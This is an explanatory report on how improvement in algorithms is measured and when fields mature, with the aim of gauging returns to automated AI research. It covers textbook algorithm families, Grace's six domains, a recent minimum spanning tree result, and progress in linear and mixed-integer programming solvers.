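# Algorithm maturity and the returns to automated AI research

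## How improvement in algorithms is measured

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure a computer follows to solve a problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two places. Researchers have worked on some algorithms, such as those for linear programming, for more than half a century. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when the costs and limits are all linear. Deep learning algorithms, which train large neural networks on data, are much newer. Interest in them grew rapidly from 2012, when a network called AlexNet classified photographs far better than its rivals.

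The difference in age matters because AI systems are taking over part of AI research. The field they work on may resemble linear programming in its early years, when large gains were easy to find, or several decades later, when each further gain took more work. To tell which, we need a way to measure improvement, and people measure old and new algorithms differently.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, excluding gains from faster hardware. Writers on AI often use the broader term "software progress," which also includes gains from better training data.

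### Worst-case step counts

Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. They write O(n²) when the number of steps grows with the square of n, so a list ten times longer takes about a hundred times as many steps. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, applied this measure to 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms for one problem. They calculate improvement by dividing the number of steps the old algorithm needs at a given n by the number the new one needs.

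One of their families solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's brute-force method of 1977 took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He soon cut that to n², Michael Shamos cut it to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n² reduces the steps by a factor of a million, and going from n³ to n reduces them by a factor of a trillion.

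These improvement factors mean little without the problem size, n. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the improvement at 15 times for 100 items and about 4 million times for 100 million items.

Step counts in this form drop constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps scores the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson rebuilt the constants for 65% of their algorithm families and found that including them hardly changed the measured gains. In everyday programming, though, the constants can be large. In the blog post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices with three plain loops in Python, which took over two minutes, while the numerical library NumPy took about 40 milliseconds. NumPy was more than 3,000 times faster mostly because of compiled code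 and better use of the chip's fast memory, which a worst-case count ignores. Sherry and Thompson also leave out parallel versions of an algorithm, savings in memory and approximate answers, which make up a good deal of AI engineering.

### Running time on benchmark problems

A more practical test is to run old and new software on the same machine and the same problems, and compare the times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) replots a series of this kind that Robert Bixby had assembled for commercial solvers. The series covers 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which are linear programs in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The solvers' speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years.

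Bixby ran Gurobi, which sells such solvers, and so had a reason to show large gains. But the test stopped any solver still running after 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time. Old solvers would have hit this limit more often, which makes them look faster than they were and understates the progress.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, while hardware became about 20 times faster. They consider the algorithmic figures serious underestimates, because the old solvers couldn't solve many problems that now take seconds, and an average of speed ratios can't include those problems.

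### Compute-equivalent gain

A neural network gives approximate answers, and nobody has a clean measure of how hard its task is. Hernandez and Brown therefore counted the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which was AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). By 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had in 2012.

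Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named the general quantity the compute-equivalent gain and gave a recipe for it:

1. Train a model the old way with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C and the new method.
3. Estimate how much computation, C′, the old way would need to match that higher performance.
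4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times as much computation to match the new one, the gain is 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far a developer can cut computation with the new method and still match the old one. The two measures agree as long as the gain is the same at every scale.

Effective compute is the amount of computation that the old method would have needed. It equals the computation used multiplied by the efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw computation grew by a factor of 300,000 over those years, so they attributed the remaining factor of 25 to better algorithms.

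Measured progress depends on several choices, including the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy tends to understate progress. It estimates that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. The choice of test matters even more. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early method for training a model on human preferences, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but brought no gain on many other language tests.

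The measured gain also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that a single series of models can improve by 63% a year against one reference and by 0% against another, because some gains grow with the amount of computation used. Effective compute also combines two kinds of progress. As the economic model *GATE* (2025) acknowledges, algorithms may reduce the compute needed to reach existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible.

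Measuring improvement in dollars gives different results again. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip.

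### From a total factor to a yearly rate

Gains in different fields have to be put on the same time scale before they can be compared. For a total gain of F over t years, the yearly factor is the t-th root of F, and the doubling time is t divided by the base-2 logarithm of F. A 16-fold gain over 8 years is four doublings, so efficiency doubles every two years and grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. The table applies the same arithmetic to the totals from Hernandez and Brown and from Koch and colleagues.

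| Case | Total gain | Years | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 16 | 8 | 1.41 | 2 years |
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 44 | 7 | 1.72 | 15 months |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 50 | 19 | 1.23 | 3.4 years |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 9 | 19 | 1.12 | 6 years |

Yearly rates can mislead when they are calculated from a very short interval. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times over a year.

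Long intervals have the opposite problem, because an average can hide the fact that progress has stopped. The maximum subarray algorithm improved by a factor of a trillion between 1977 and 1982 and did not improve after that. Spread over the 44 years to 2021, the gain still averages 87% a year.

### Signs of a mature field

A domain is mature when further gains are small, hard to find, or close to a known limit. Age alone doesn't show whether a domain is mature, so it helps to have signs that one can check.

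The most obvious sign of maturity is a falling yearly rate of improvement. Sherry and Thompson found that about a third of the algorithm families then known improved during the 1970s. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) reports that the share had fallen to 7% by the 2010s.

To explain the fall, Liu looked for lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, an algorithm that sorts n items must be able to distinguish all n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. An algorithm that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows in proportion to n log n. Mergesort, a standard method, already achieves that growth rate, so its headroom,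 meaning the largest further gain possible before a known limit, is at most a constant factor.

Some bounds are weaker evidence than this. For edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another, the proof that the 1968 algorithm is essentially optimal depends on an unproven conjecture. For matrix multiplication, Liu lists only the trivial bound, the time it takes to read the input. A wide gap between the best algorithm and the best bound may mean that large gains remain, or only that nobody has proved a better bound. Nobody has a comparable bound for the computation needed to train a language model to a given ability, so this check is unavailable for most of AI.

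Another sign of maturity is that new improvements help only with the largest or hardest problems. Since 1990 theorists have repeatedly found methods that lower the exponent in the running time of matrix multiplication, but Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of them. The constant factors in these methods are so large that they would be slower than older methods on any matrix people actually multiply.

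The last sign is that each gain takes more effort, which can happen even while the yearly rate of improvement holds steady. Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

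The yearly rate of improvement should be reported with the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The returns are 1 if efficiency doubles over that period and 2 if it quadruples. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. This is because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. The argument assumes that thinking is the only input, but real research also needs experiments, which require their own computation.

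A neglected field can show as little improvement as a mature one. Sherry and Thompson say that some of the algorithm families that barely improved may already be optimal, while others may have had little attention. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a case of neglect from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. One routine counted how often each French word appeared in sentences paired with each English word. It went through all 900 million possible word pairs and searched 100,000 sentence pairs for each one, which took about 90 trillion operations. Going through the sentence pairs instead, and counting only the word pairs in them, takes about 10 million operations and required no new theory.

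A flat record suggests maturity if people have worked hard on the problem for decades, and neglect if hardly anyone has. Effort is hard to observe, though. For linear programming and several other fields, Epoch AI had to estimate it by counting the people who published papers, which would miss engineers who publish nothing.

Progress on a mature problem can also resume when people change the requirements for a solution, for example by accepting an approximate one. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm handles up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest. Approximation brought large gains to only about a fifth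 of the 118 problems in the survey. Deep learning already produces approximate answers, so this source of improvement is no longer available to it.

### The AI stack and durable returns

An AI system has several layers, and research can improve any of them. Chips are the processors that do the arithmetic. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. Model design covers the structure of the network and the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network during training. Data work means choosing, cleaning and producing the material a model learns from. Post-training shapes a model for use after pretraining, the long general stage of training. Inference software runs the model once it is deployed.

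No single measure suits all of these. Compute-equivalent gain works fairly well for model design, data and post-training, but badly for kernels. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central operation in language models, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so it would register as no improvement by that measure. Running time is a better test for kernels and inference software, though the result then depends on the particular machine.

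A return is durable if it continues as effort grows and survives a change of scale or hardware. The return on the scikit-learn repair does not continue with more effort, because the repair can be made only once. Many ideas for training language models work in small runs but not in large ones, and Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on how often this happens. A kernel tuned to one chip may need rewriting for the next. A gain can also last after the returns to further work have ended. Kadane's algorithm works on any machine and any length of list, and its advantage over brute force grows as lists get longer. But every algorithm for the problem has to read the whole list, so further research can speed it up only by a constant factor.

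## Textbook algorithms across 113 families

Kadane's trillion-fold gain is an extreme case. To study typical algorithms, Sherry and Thompson needed a sample that wasn't selected for success, so they drew it from teaching material. They used the courses of 20 leading computer science departments to list 11 subjects, ranging from databases to bioinformatics. They then chose one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, which gave 57 books because some subjects had no early textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper had addressed it, which excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. They traced the history of each of the 113 families through the books and more than 1,137 research papers.

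Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case step count, for example from n^2.9 to n^2.8. Halving the running time did not count. Nor did moving from one exponential running time to another, since neither is practical on large inputs. The average family contains eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the original one, so most published algorithms don't affect the results.

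### How many families improved

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For most of the rest, the rate of improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
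| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The hardware comparison uses SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. A conference version of the survey, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, an average of about 32% a year over those 39 years. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items. The conference version covers 128 families instead of 113, but its results are almost the same: 13% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% beat hardware at the three sizes. The findings therefore don't depend on the exact choice of textbook problems.

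The fastest-improving families are mostly problems whose first algorithm took exponential time and whose later ones took polynomial time, meaning a fixed power of n. One example is the optimal binary search tree, an arrangement of stored items that makes frequent lookups short. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n the same year. That is still the best exact result, so all of the family's progress came in one year. Algorithms improve in rare jumps, unlike hardware, which improved smoothly. Between 1940 and 2019, an n² algorithm had about a 0.5% chance per year of being replaced by one that takes n steps.

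These jumps became rarer after the 1970s, as did new families, 23 of which had appeared in that decade. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their limits, researchers had used up the easy ideas, or approximate methods had drawn people away. The first and last explanations have some support. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and others in which about half of the problems already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate. They also report that work on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s and that work on approximation is still growing.

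The half of the families that reached their limit is not the same half that barely improved. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem, for example, improved enormously before reaching their limit.

### Why the size of the problem matters

If a new method takes n log₂ n steps where the old one took n², it cuts the number of steps by a factor of n² / (n log₂ n), or n / log₂ n.

For a thousand items, log₂ n is about 10. The old method takes a million steps and the new one about 10,000, so the gain is about 100-fold. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20. The old method takes a trillion steps and the new one about 20 million, so the gain is about 50,000-fold.

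Averaged over 40 years, this one discovery is equivalent to an improvement of 12% a year for a thousand items, 31% for a million and 54% for a billion. Hardware improved by 32% a year, so the algorithm's progress was slower, about equal or faster depending on the size of the user's problem. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where some gains grow with the amount of training computation.

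Constant factors change these figures. If each step of the new method takes ten times as long, the gain falls to 10 at a thousand items and 5,000 at a million, and the old method is faster below about 60 items. An asymptotic gain, meaning a better growth rate, always makes an algorithm faster on large enough inputs, but those inputs may be larger than anyone will ever need.

### Lower bounds and ways around them

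A lower bound that matches the best known algorithm ends this kind of progress, and matrix multiplication reached that point in 2026. Liu's 2021 survey had listed only the trivial lower bound for it. Bill Gasarch recounts the later results in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In August, Google DeepMind brought the exponent for multiplying two n-by-n matrices below 2.37117. In October, OpenAI reached 2.25, and in November it proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications. Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a long period without new results, and it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

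Further work on matrix multiplication in that model can now improve only constant factors and other factors too small to change the exponent. Even the last cut, which lowered the exponent from 2.37117 to 2.25, was modest at ordinary sizes. For matrices with 1,000 rows, it reduces the step count by a factor of 2.3, ignoring any change in the constants.

Other lower bounds leave much more room for faster algorithms. The permanent of an n × n matrix is similar to the determinant but much harder to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two proofs about it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI released the proofs on the same day in November, and both show that the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far above either bound, so the proofs rule out a polynomial method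 without showing that the present one is close to the best.

A lower bound also applies only to the problem as its proof defines it, including which operations the algorithm may use, how accurate the answer must be, and whether the method may use randomness. Sorting a million items by comparing them needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. That bound doesn't apply to counting sort, which makes no comparisons. Counting sort uses each value as a position in a table and tallies how often that value occurs, which takes about 4n steps for n whole numbers no larger than n.

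Accepting an approximate answer can also make a problem faster to solve. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the distance between every two points in a network. For networks whose links all have the same length and run both ways, many exact methods take about n³ steps for n points. A 1999 algorithm takes about n^2.5 steps, apart from a small logarithmic factor, but its distances may be too long by up to two links. Li and colleagues found that approximation raised the share of problems solvable in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the input, from 35% to 43%. They also found that between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an exact polynomial-time method, could be approximated in polynomial time.

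About half of the 118 problems in that survey have no approximation algorithm, in some cases because the problem is a yes-or-no question, which can't have a nearly correct answer.

Parallel machines can also raise new questions about a solved problem. Bipartite matching is the task of pairing the members of two groups, given a list of acceptable pairs. Algorithms for a single processor have long solved it in polynomial time. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that five researchers proved in June that a polynomial number of processors working together can solve it in time that grows only as a power of log n. The question had been open since the 1980s.

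However, the processors have to be available, and even n² of them would be a million for a thousand people on each side. Li and colleagues put typical parallel speedups at 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and up to about a million times on a supercomputer. Parallel work also saves time without reducing total computation, so it wouldn't count as algorithmic progress in the sense used for AI training.

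### Grace's six domains

Eight years before the textbook survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined fields where people had kept records of performance. Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know how quickly AI systems might improve once progress became a matter of improving algorithms. She collected contest results, rating lists and published records, and tried to subtract the contribution of hardware where it had also changed.

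| Field | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, in contests | 5–15% a year | Held fixed |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | Held fixed |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring | Record grew about 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |

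SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true. Elo points measure playing strength, and a chess program that gains 50 points would score about 57% against its old version. In Go, a stone is one unit of head start for the weaker player. Grace's last domain was machine learning, where gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply over the decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

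Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Algorithms have contributed as much as hardware if hardware accounts for half of all progress in a field, and half as much if it accounts for two-thirds.

Grace acknowledges that her results may be biased because she chose fields with good data, and people tend to keep data on things that are improving. She advises readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, and to trust contests planned in advance over comparisons made afterwards. Her SAT evidence supports this advice, since surveys that chose their test problems after the fact show much faster progress than the contests do. Hernandez and Brown add that most of the estimates require considerable judgement.

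The textbook survey suggests how large the bias could be. At a problem size of a million items, 70% of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware, and nearly half hardly improved at all. The comparison is loose because their survey excluded problems with no mathematically exact answer, such as chess and Go. Still, Grace's range is better read as describing fields that attract steady work and have a clear measure of success. AI is such a field, so her sample is a more useful precedent for AI than for algorithms in general. Her records contain mostly results and very little about how many people worked to produce them, so they can't be used to estimate the returns to research effort.

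### Minimum spanning trees

AI systems are now working on textbook problems. One of the oldest is the minimum spanning tree. Given n towns and m possible cables between them, each with a price, the task is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town. The standard methods rely on two facts. The cheapest cable leaving any group of towns is always safe to buy, and the most expensive cable on any loop is always safe to discard. Kruskal's 1956 method sorts the cables by price and buys each one that doesn't close a loop, which takes on the order of m log m steps.

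Any method has to look at every cable, so it needs time at least proportional to m. Bernard Chazelle's 2000 algorithm comes very close to that limit, taking on the order of m × α(m, n) steps, where α is the inverse Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows extraordinarily fast, so its inverse hardly grows at all. Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, so, constants aside, the algorithm could be improved by at most a factor of four.

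Researchers had also reached linear time under looser rules, as *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* recounts. Karger, Klein and Tarjan's 1995 algorithm makes random choices and takes linear time on average. Fredman and Willard's method doesn't rely only on comparing prices. Finding a linear-time method that used only comparisons and made no random choices remained an open problem until November 2026, when Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Their proof uses a procedure called Find and Project to identify cables that can be discarded.

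Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, describes a refined version of the method. In outline, it works like this:

1. Buy cables that are certain to belong to the answer and merge the towns they connect, until relatively few towns remain.
2. Connect towns by cheap cables to a small set of hubs, which the paper calls portals.
3. Replace a cable between two towns with one between their hubs. This gives smaller networks, to which the same steps apply.
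4. Use the results to build a set of cables that rules out others. A cable is unnecessary if its two ends are already connected by cables that cost no more.
5. Solve the problem exactly for the few cables that are left.

The total number of comparisons stays linear because each round leaves so few cables for the next. If a round on m cables takes c × m comparisons and leaves a fraction f of them, the total is at most c × m × (1 + f + f² + …), or c × m / (1 − f). In Zadeh's version f is below 0.0028, so the later rounds add less than 0.3% to the comparisons made in the first.

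In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any deterministic comparison method could be, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. Khanna, Putterman and Song showed that a linear number of comparisons is enough, so the 2002 algorithm already ran in linear time. Their result made no existing program faster.

The constants were also poor. Eriksson published the earliest explicit figure, 944 comparisons per cable, on 27 November. Kruskal's method needs about 19 per cable for a network with a million cables. It would need 944 only if the network had around 2⁹⁴⁵ cables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

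By the end of the month Zadeh, who used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments, had cut the figure to 5.824. Under Sherry and Thompson's rules, this 162-fold reduction would not count as an improvement, because the growth rate is the same. Removing α would count, though it saves at most a factor of four.

Zadeh's figure counts only comparisons between prices, so it is a poor guide to running time. Even by that count, the new method doesn't always have the best guarantee. For a million towns and 100 million cables, a 2012 version of Prim's algorithm, another classic method, needs at most about 3.3 comparisons per cable. Zadeh also proved that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per cable with any method, so the worst-case guarantee can improve by at most a further factor of 3.55.

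## Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming has a long record of measured running times because companies that sell solvers, the software that finds the best plan, compete on speed. Researchers have compared releases going back to the late 1980s.

### How solvers work

Suppose a bakery has 24 kilograms of flour and 6 hours of oven time. A tray of bread takes 6 kilograms and 1 hour, and earns $5. A tray of cakes takes 4 kilograms and 2 hours, and earns $4. For x trays of bread and y trays of cakes, the linear program is to make 5x + 4y as large as possible, subject to:

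- 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (flour)
- x + 2y ≤ 6 (oven time)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the plans that meet these limits fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). Because profit is linear, no plan in the region earns more than the best corner. The best corner is 3 trays of bread and 1.5 of cakes, which earns $21.

George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region, towards higher profit. From (0, 0) it could go to (4, 0), which earns $20, and then to (3, 1.5), which earns $21. The next corner, (0, 3), earns only $12, so the method stops at (3, 1.5).

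Barrier methods, also known as interior-point methods, go through the middle of the region instead. They add a penalty that grows near the edges and weaken it step by step, so the plan approaches the best corner from inside. Narendra Karmarkar published the first practical method of this kind in 1984. Each step requires solving a large system of linear equations, which is usually the slowest part of the work, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Neither approach is best for every problem, so most commercial solvers include both. Some start with a barrier method and finish with simplex to reach an exact corner.

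If the bakery can sell only whole trays, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, and rounding doesn't solve it. Rounding the cakes down gives a profit of $19, and rounding them up takes 26 kilograms of flour. The usual approach is branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-tray rule and solve the linear program. The answer is $21, so no whole-tray plan can earn more.
2. The plan has 1.5 trays of cakes, so split the problem in two: at most 1 tray of cakes, or at least 2.
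3. With at least 2, the best plan is (2, 2), which earns $18. With at most 1, it is 3⅓ trays of bread and 1 of cakes, which earns $20.67.
4. Split the second case again. At most 3 trays of bread gives $19, and at least 4 gives (4, 0), which earns $20.
5. No fractional cases remain, so $20 is the best possible.

That took five linear programs, or nodes. The number of nodes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so solvers try to avoid branching. One way is to add a cutting plane, an extra constraint that removes fractional plans but no whole-number ones. In the bakery example, adding an eighth of the flour limit to a quarter of the oven limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, x + y ≤ 4. With that constraint added, the first linear program gives (4, 0), so the solver doesn't need to branch.

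### The fast years

Bixby (2017) recalls in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* that by the mid-1980s people thought linear programming software had improved about as much as it could. Bixby also describes an airline model from that time that nobody could solve, though it had only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. Barrier methods then improved on the performance of existing software, and simplex codes unexpectedly improved enough to match them.

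Bixby's 2002 study, as quoted by Koch and colleagues, found that algorithms and machines each became about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001. Together, these gains cut a year of computing to less than 30 seconds. The algorithmic speedup works out to an average of about 64% a year.

His best-known example is a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002 he ran the 1988 version of the CPLEX solver on it, which took 29.8 days on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was therefore about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version, which is about one doubling a year for 15 years.

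Bixby (2015), in an earlier talk with the same title, adds that the algorithm was Dantzig's original simplex method. Sherry and Thompson's survey counts only better growth rates, so it would exclude the whole gain. The model is also an extreme case, because its gain was more than 40 times the thousandfold average.

By the end of this period, smaller models were improving less. From 1997 to 2001, the average gain across 677 linear programs was only 2.3-fold, though models with more than 500,000 rows gained over 20-fold.

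Rapid progress in mixed-integer solvers came later. Mathematicians had worked on cutting planes since the 1950s, but commercial solvers still relied mainly on branch and bound until 1998, when CPLEX's developers worked through what Bixby calls the theoretical backlog. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment that switched off one kind of cut at a time. The solver slowed most without Ralph Gomory's cut of 1960, the oldest in the test.

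On one supply-chain scheduling problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX explored 489,870 nodes in almost an hour, while the 2007 version, which used four kinds of cut, needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. Mixed-integer programming in 1997 was partly a neglected field, in the sense used earlier, and a good deal of the progress after 1998 came from published ideas that solvers had not yet used.

### The best old solvers against the best new ones

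Koch and colleagues made the most careful later measurement. Different solvers are fastest on different problems, sometimes by a factor of 1,000, so the study compared virtual best solvers, which take the time of the fastest real solver in a group for each problem. The old group contained versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003, and the new group contained versions of those three plus Gurobi and COPT from 2017 to 2020. MOSEK and COPT ran only on the linear programs.

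Both groups ran on the same modern computer with default settings. To measure hardware separately, the researchers ran old code on a Pentium III and on the modern machine. Over 20 years, the gains from algorithms and hardware convert to these rates:

| Source of improvement | Total gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, linear programs | 9 | 12% |
| Algorithms, mixed-integer programs | 50 | 22% |
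| Hardware | 20 | 16% |

The figure for mixed-integer programs is 23% if we count 19 years, as in the earlier table. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, and the study kept their best time, so the first two rows include some benefit from parallel hardware.

For linear programs, the fall from 64% to 12% a year is a strong sign of maturity, although the test problems differ. Koch and colleagues' description of the period also fits this picture. They found little theoretical progress and attributed the gains to better handling of matrices that are mostly zeros, better simplification before solving, and parallel barrier methods. Often no individual algorithm in a solver had become faster, but the best available choice was faster than before. With very few exceptions, the old codes could still solve today's linear programs given enough time and memory.

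### Why the averages mislead

The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339 in the test, that both the old and new solvers solved. On MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark of 240 problems, the old solvers could not solve 149 within 24 hours. The new ones solved these in an average of 104 seconds.

Scoring the old solvers' failures at the time limit makes the gain depend on that limit. On MIPLIB 2017, Koch and colleagues find a 37-fold gain with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, a common type of penalty, the gain becomes 8,125-fold. The gain from the same runs therefore ranges from 20% to 57% a year, depending on the scoring rule.

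A similar effect probably explains a large disagreement over earlier years. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX and found an average speedup of 68-fold, or 30% a year. Bixby gives 29,530-fold for the same two versions, or about 90% a year. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, so a direct comparison leaves out most of the time it would have needed. Bixby multiplied together the gains from each version to the next. Neighbouring versions are closer in speed, so the time limit distorts each comparison less. His method may be more accurate for hard problems, but its result applies to a user whose problems kept getting harder.

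Koch and colleagues also describe a life cycle for individual problems. A problem first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm. Solvers then get steadily faster at it until it counts as easy, and after that only hardware helps. One old problem, for example, took two seconds with either group of solvers. Measured progress would therefore depend on the test set, ranging from almost none on a set full of easy problems to rapid on a set full of recently solved ones.

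Tuning biases the comparison in the opposite direction, in favor of newer versions, because solver companies tuned their software on the MIPLIB problems, especially the 2010 and 2017 sets. Older versions might also have gained more than newer ones from hand-tuned settings, which the study did not test.

Mixed-integer programming now shows some signs of maturity too. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, although every release still brought significant gains. The more recent *Agentic MIP Research* (2026) reports that version 10.0 of SCIP, a leading open-source solver, solved two more problems on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark than version 9.0.

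### Linear programming on graphics processors

In a 2017 talk Bixby said, as he had in 2015, that there had been "little progress since 2004" in linear programming algorithms. But he thought more work was needed. He mentioned electricity auctions that still needed faster solvers, and estimated that slow linear programming blocked about 2% of mixed-integer models.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can do thousands of similar calculations at once, but as of 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. Simplex and barrier methods solve systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, which GPUs do badly. PDLP, a newer solver with several GPU versions, avoids solving those systems. It uses a first-order method, which needs only slopes, and alternately adjusts a candidate solution and a set of weights on the constraints.

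The bakery shows what the prices do. If flour costs $0.75 a kilogram and oven time $0.50 an hour, a tray of bread costs exactly the $5 it earns, and a tray of cakes exactly its $4. The bakery's whole stock of flour and oven time is then worth $21, so no plan can earn more than $21. PDLP looks for such a matching plan and prices. In outline:

1. Make more of any product that earns more than its resources cost at current prices, and less of any that earns less.
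2. Raise the price of any resource that the plan overuses, and lower the price of any that it leaves over. This step looks slightly ahead, by assuming that the last change to the plan will continue, which keeps the process from going round in circles.
3. Repeat until the plan almost meets the limits and its profit almost equals the value of the resources.

Most of the computation in each round is multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which GPUs do well. The method needs many more rounds than a barrier method, but each round takes little computation.

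This line of work is improving quickly. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that their solver is 7.1 to 8.4 times faster than cuPDLP.jl, an earlier GPU version of PDLP, on linear programs from MIPLIB 2017, and 9.9 to 11.5 times faster on a benchmark maintained by Hans Mittelmann. They attribute the speedup to better rules for restarting the method and balancing its two kinds of step, to simplifying the problem beforehand, and to careful GPU programming.

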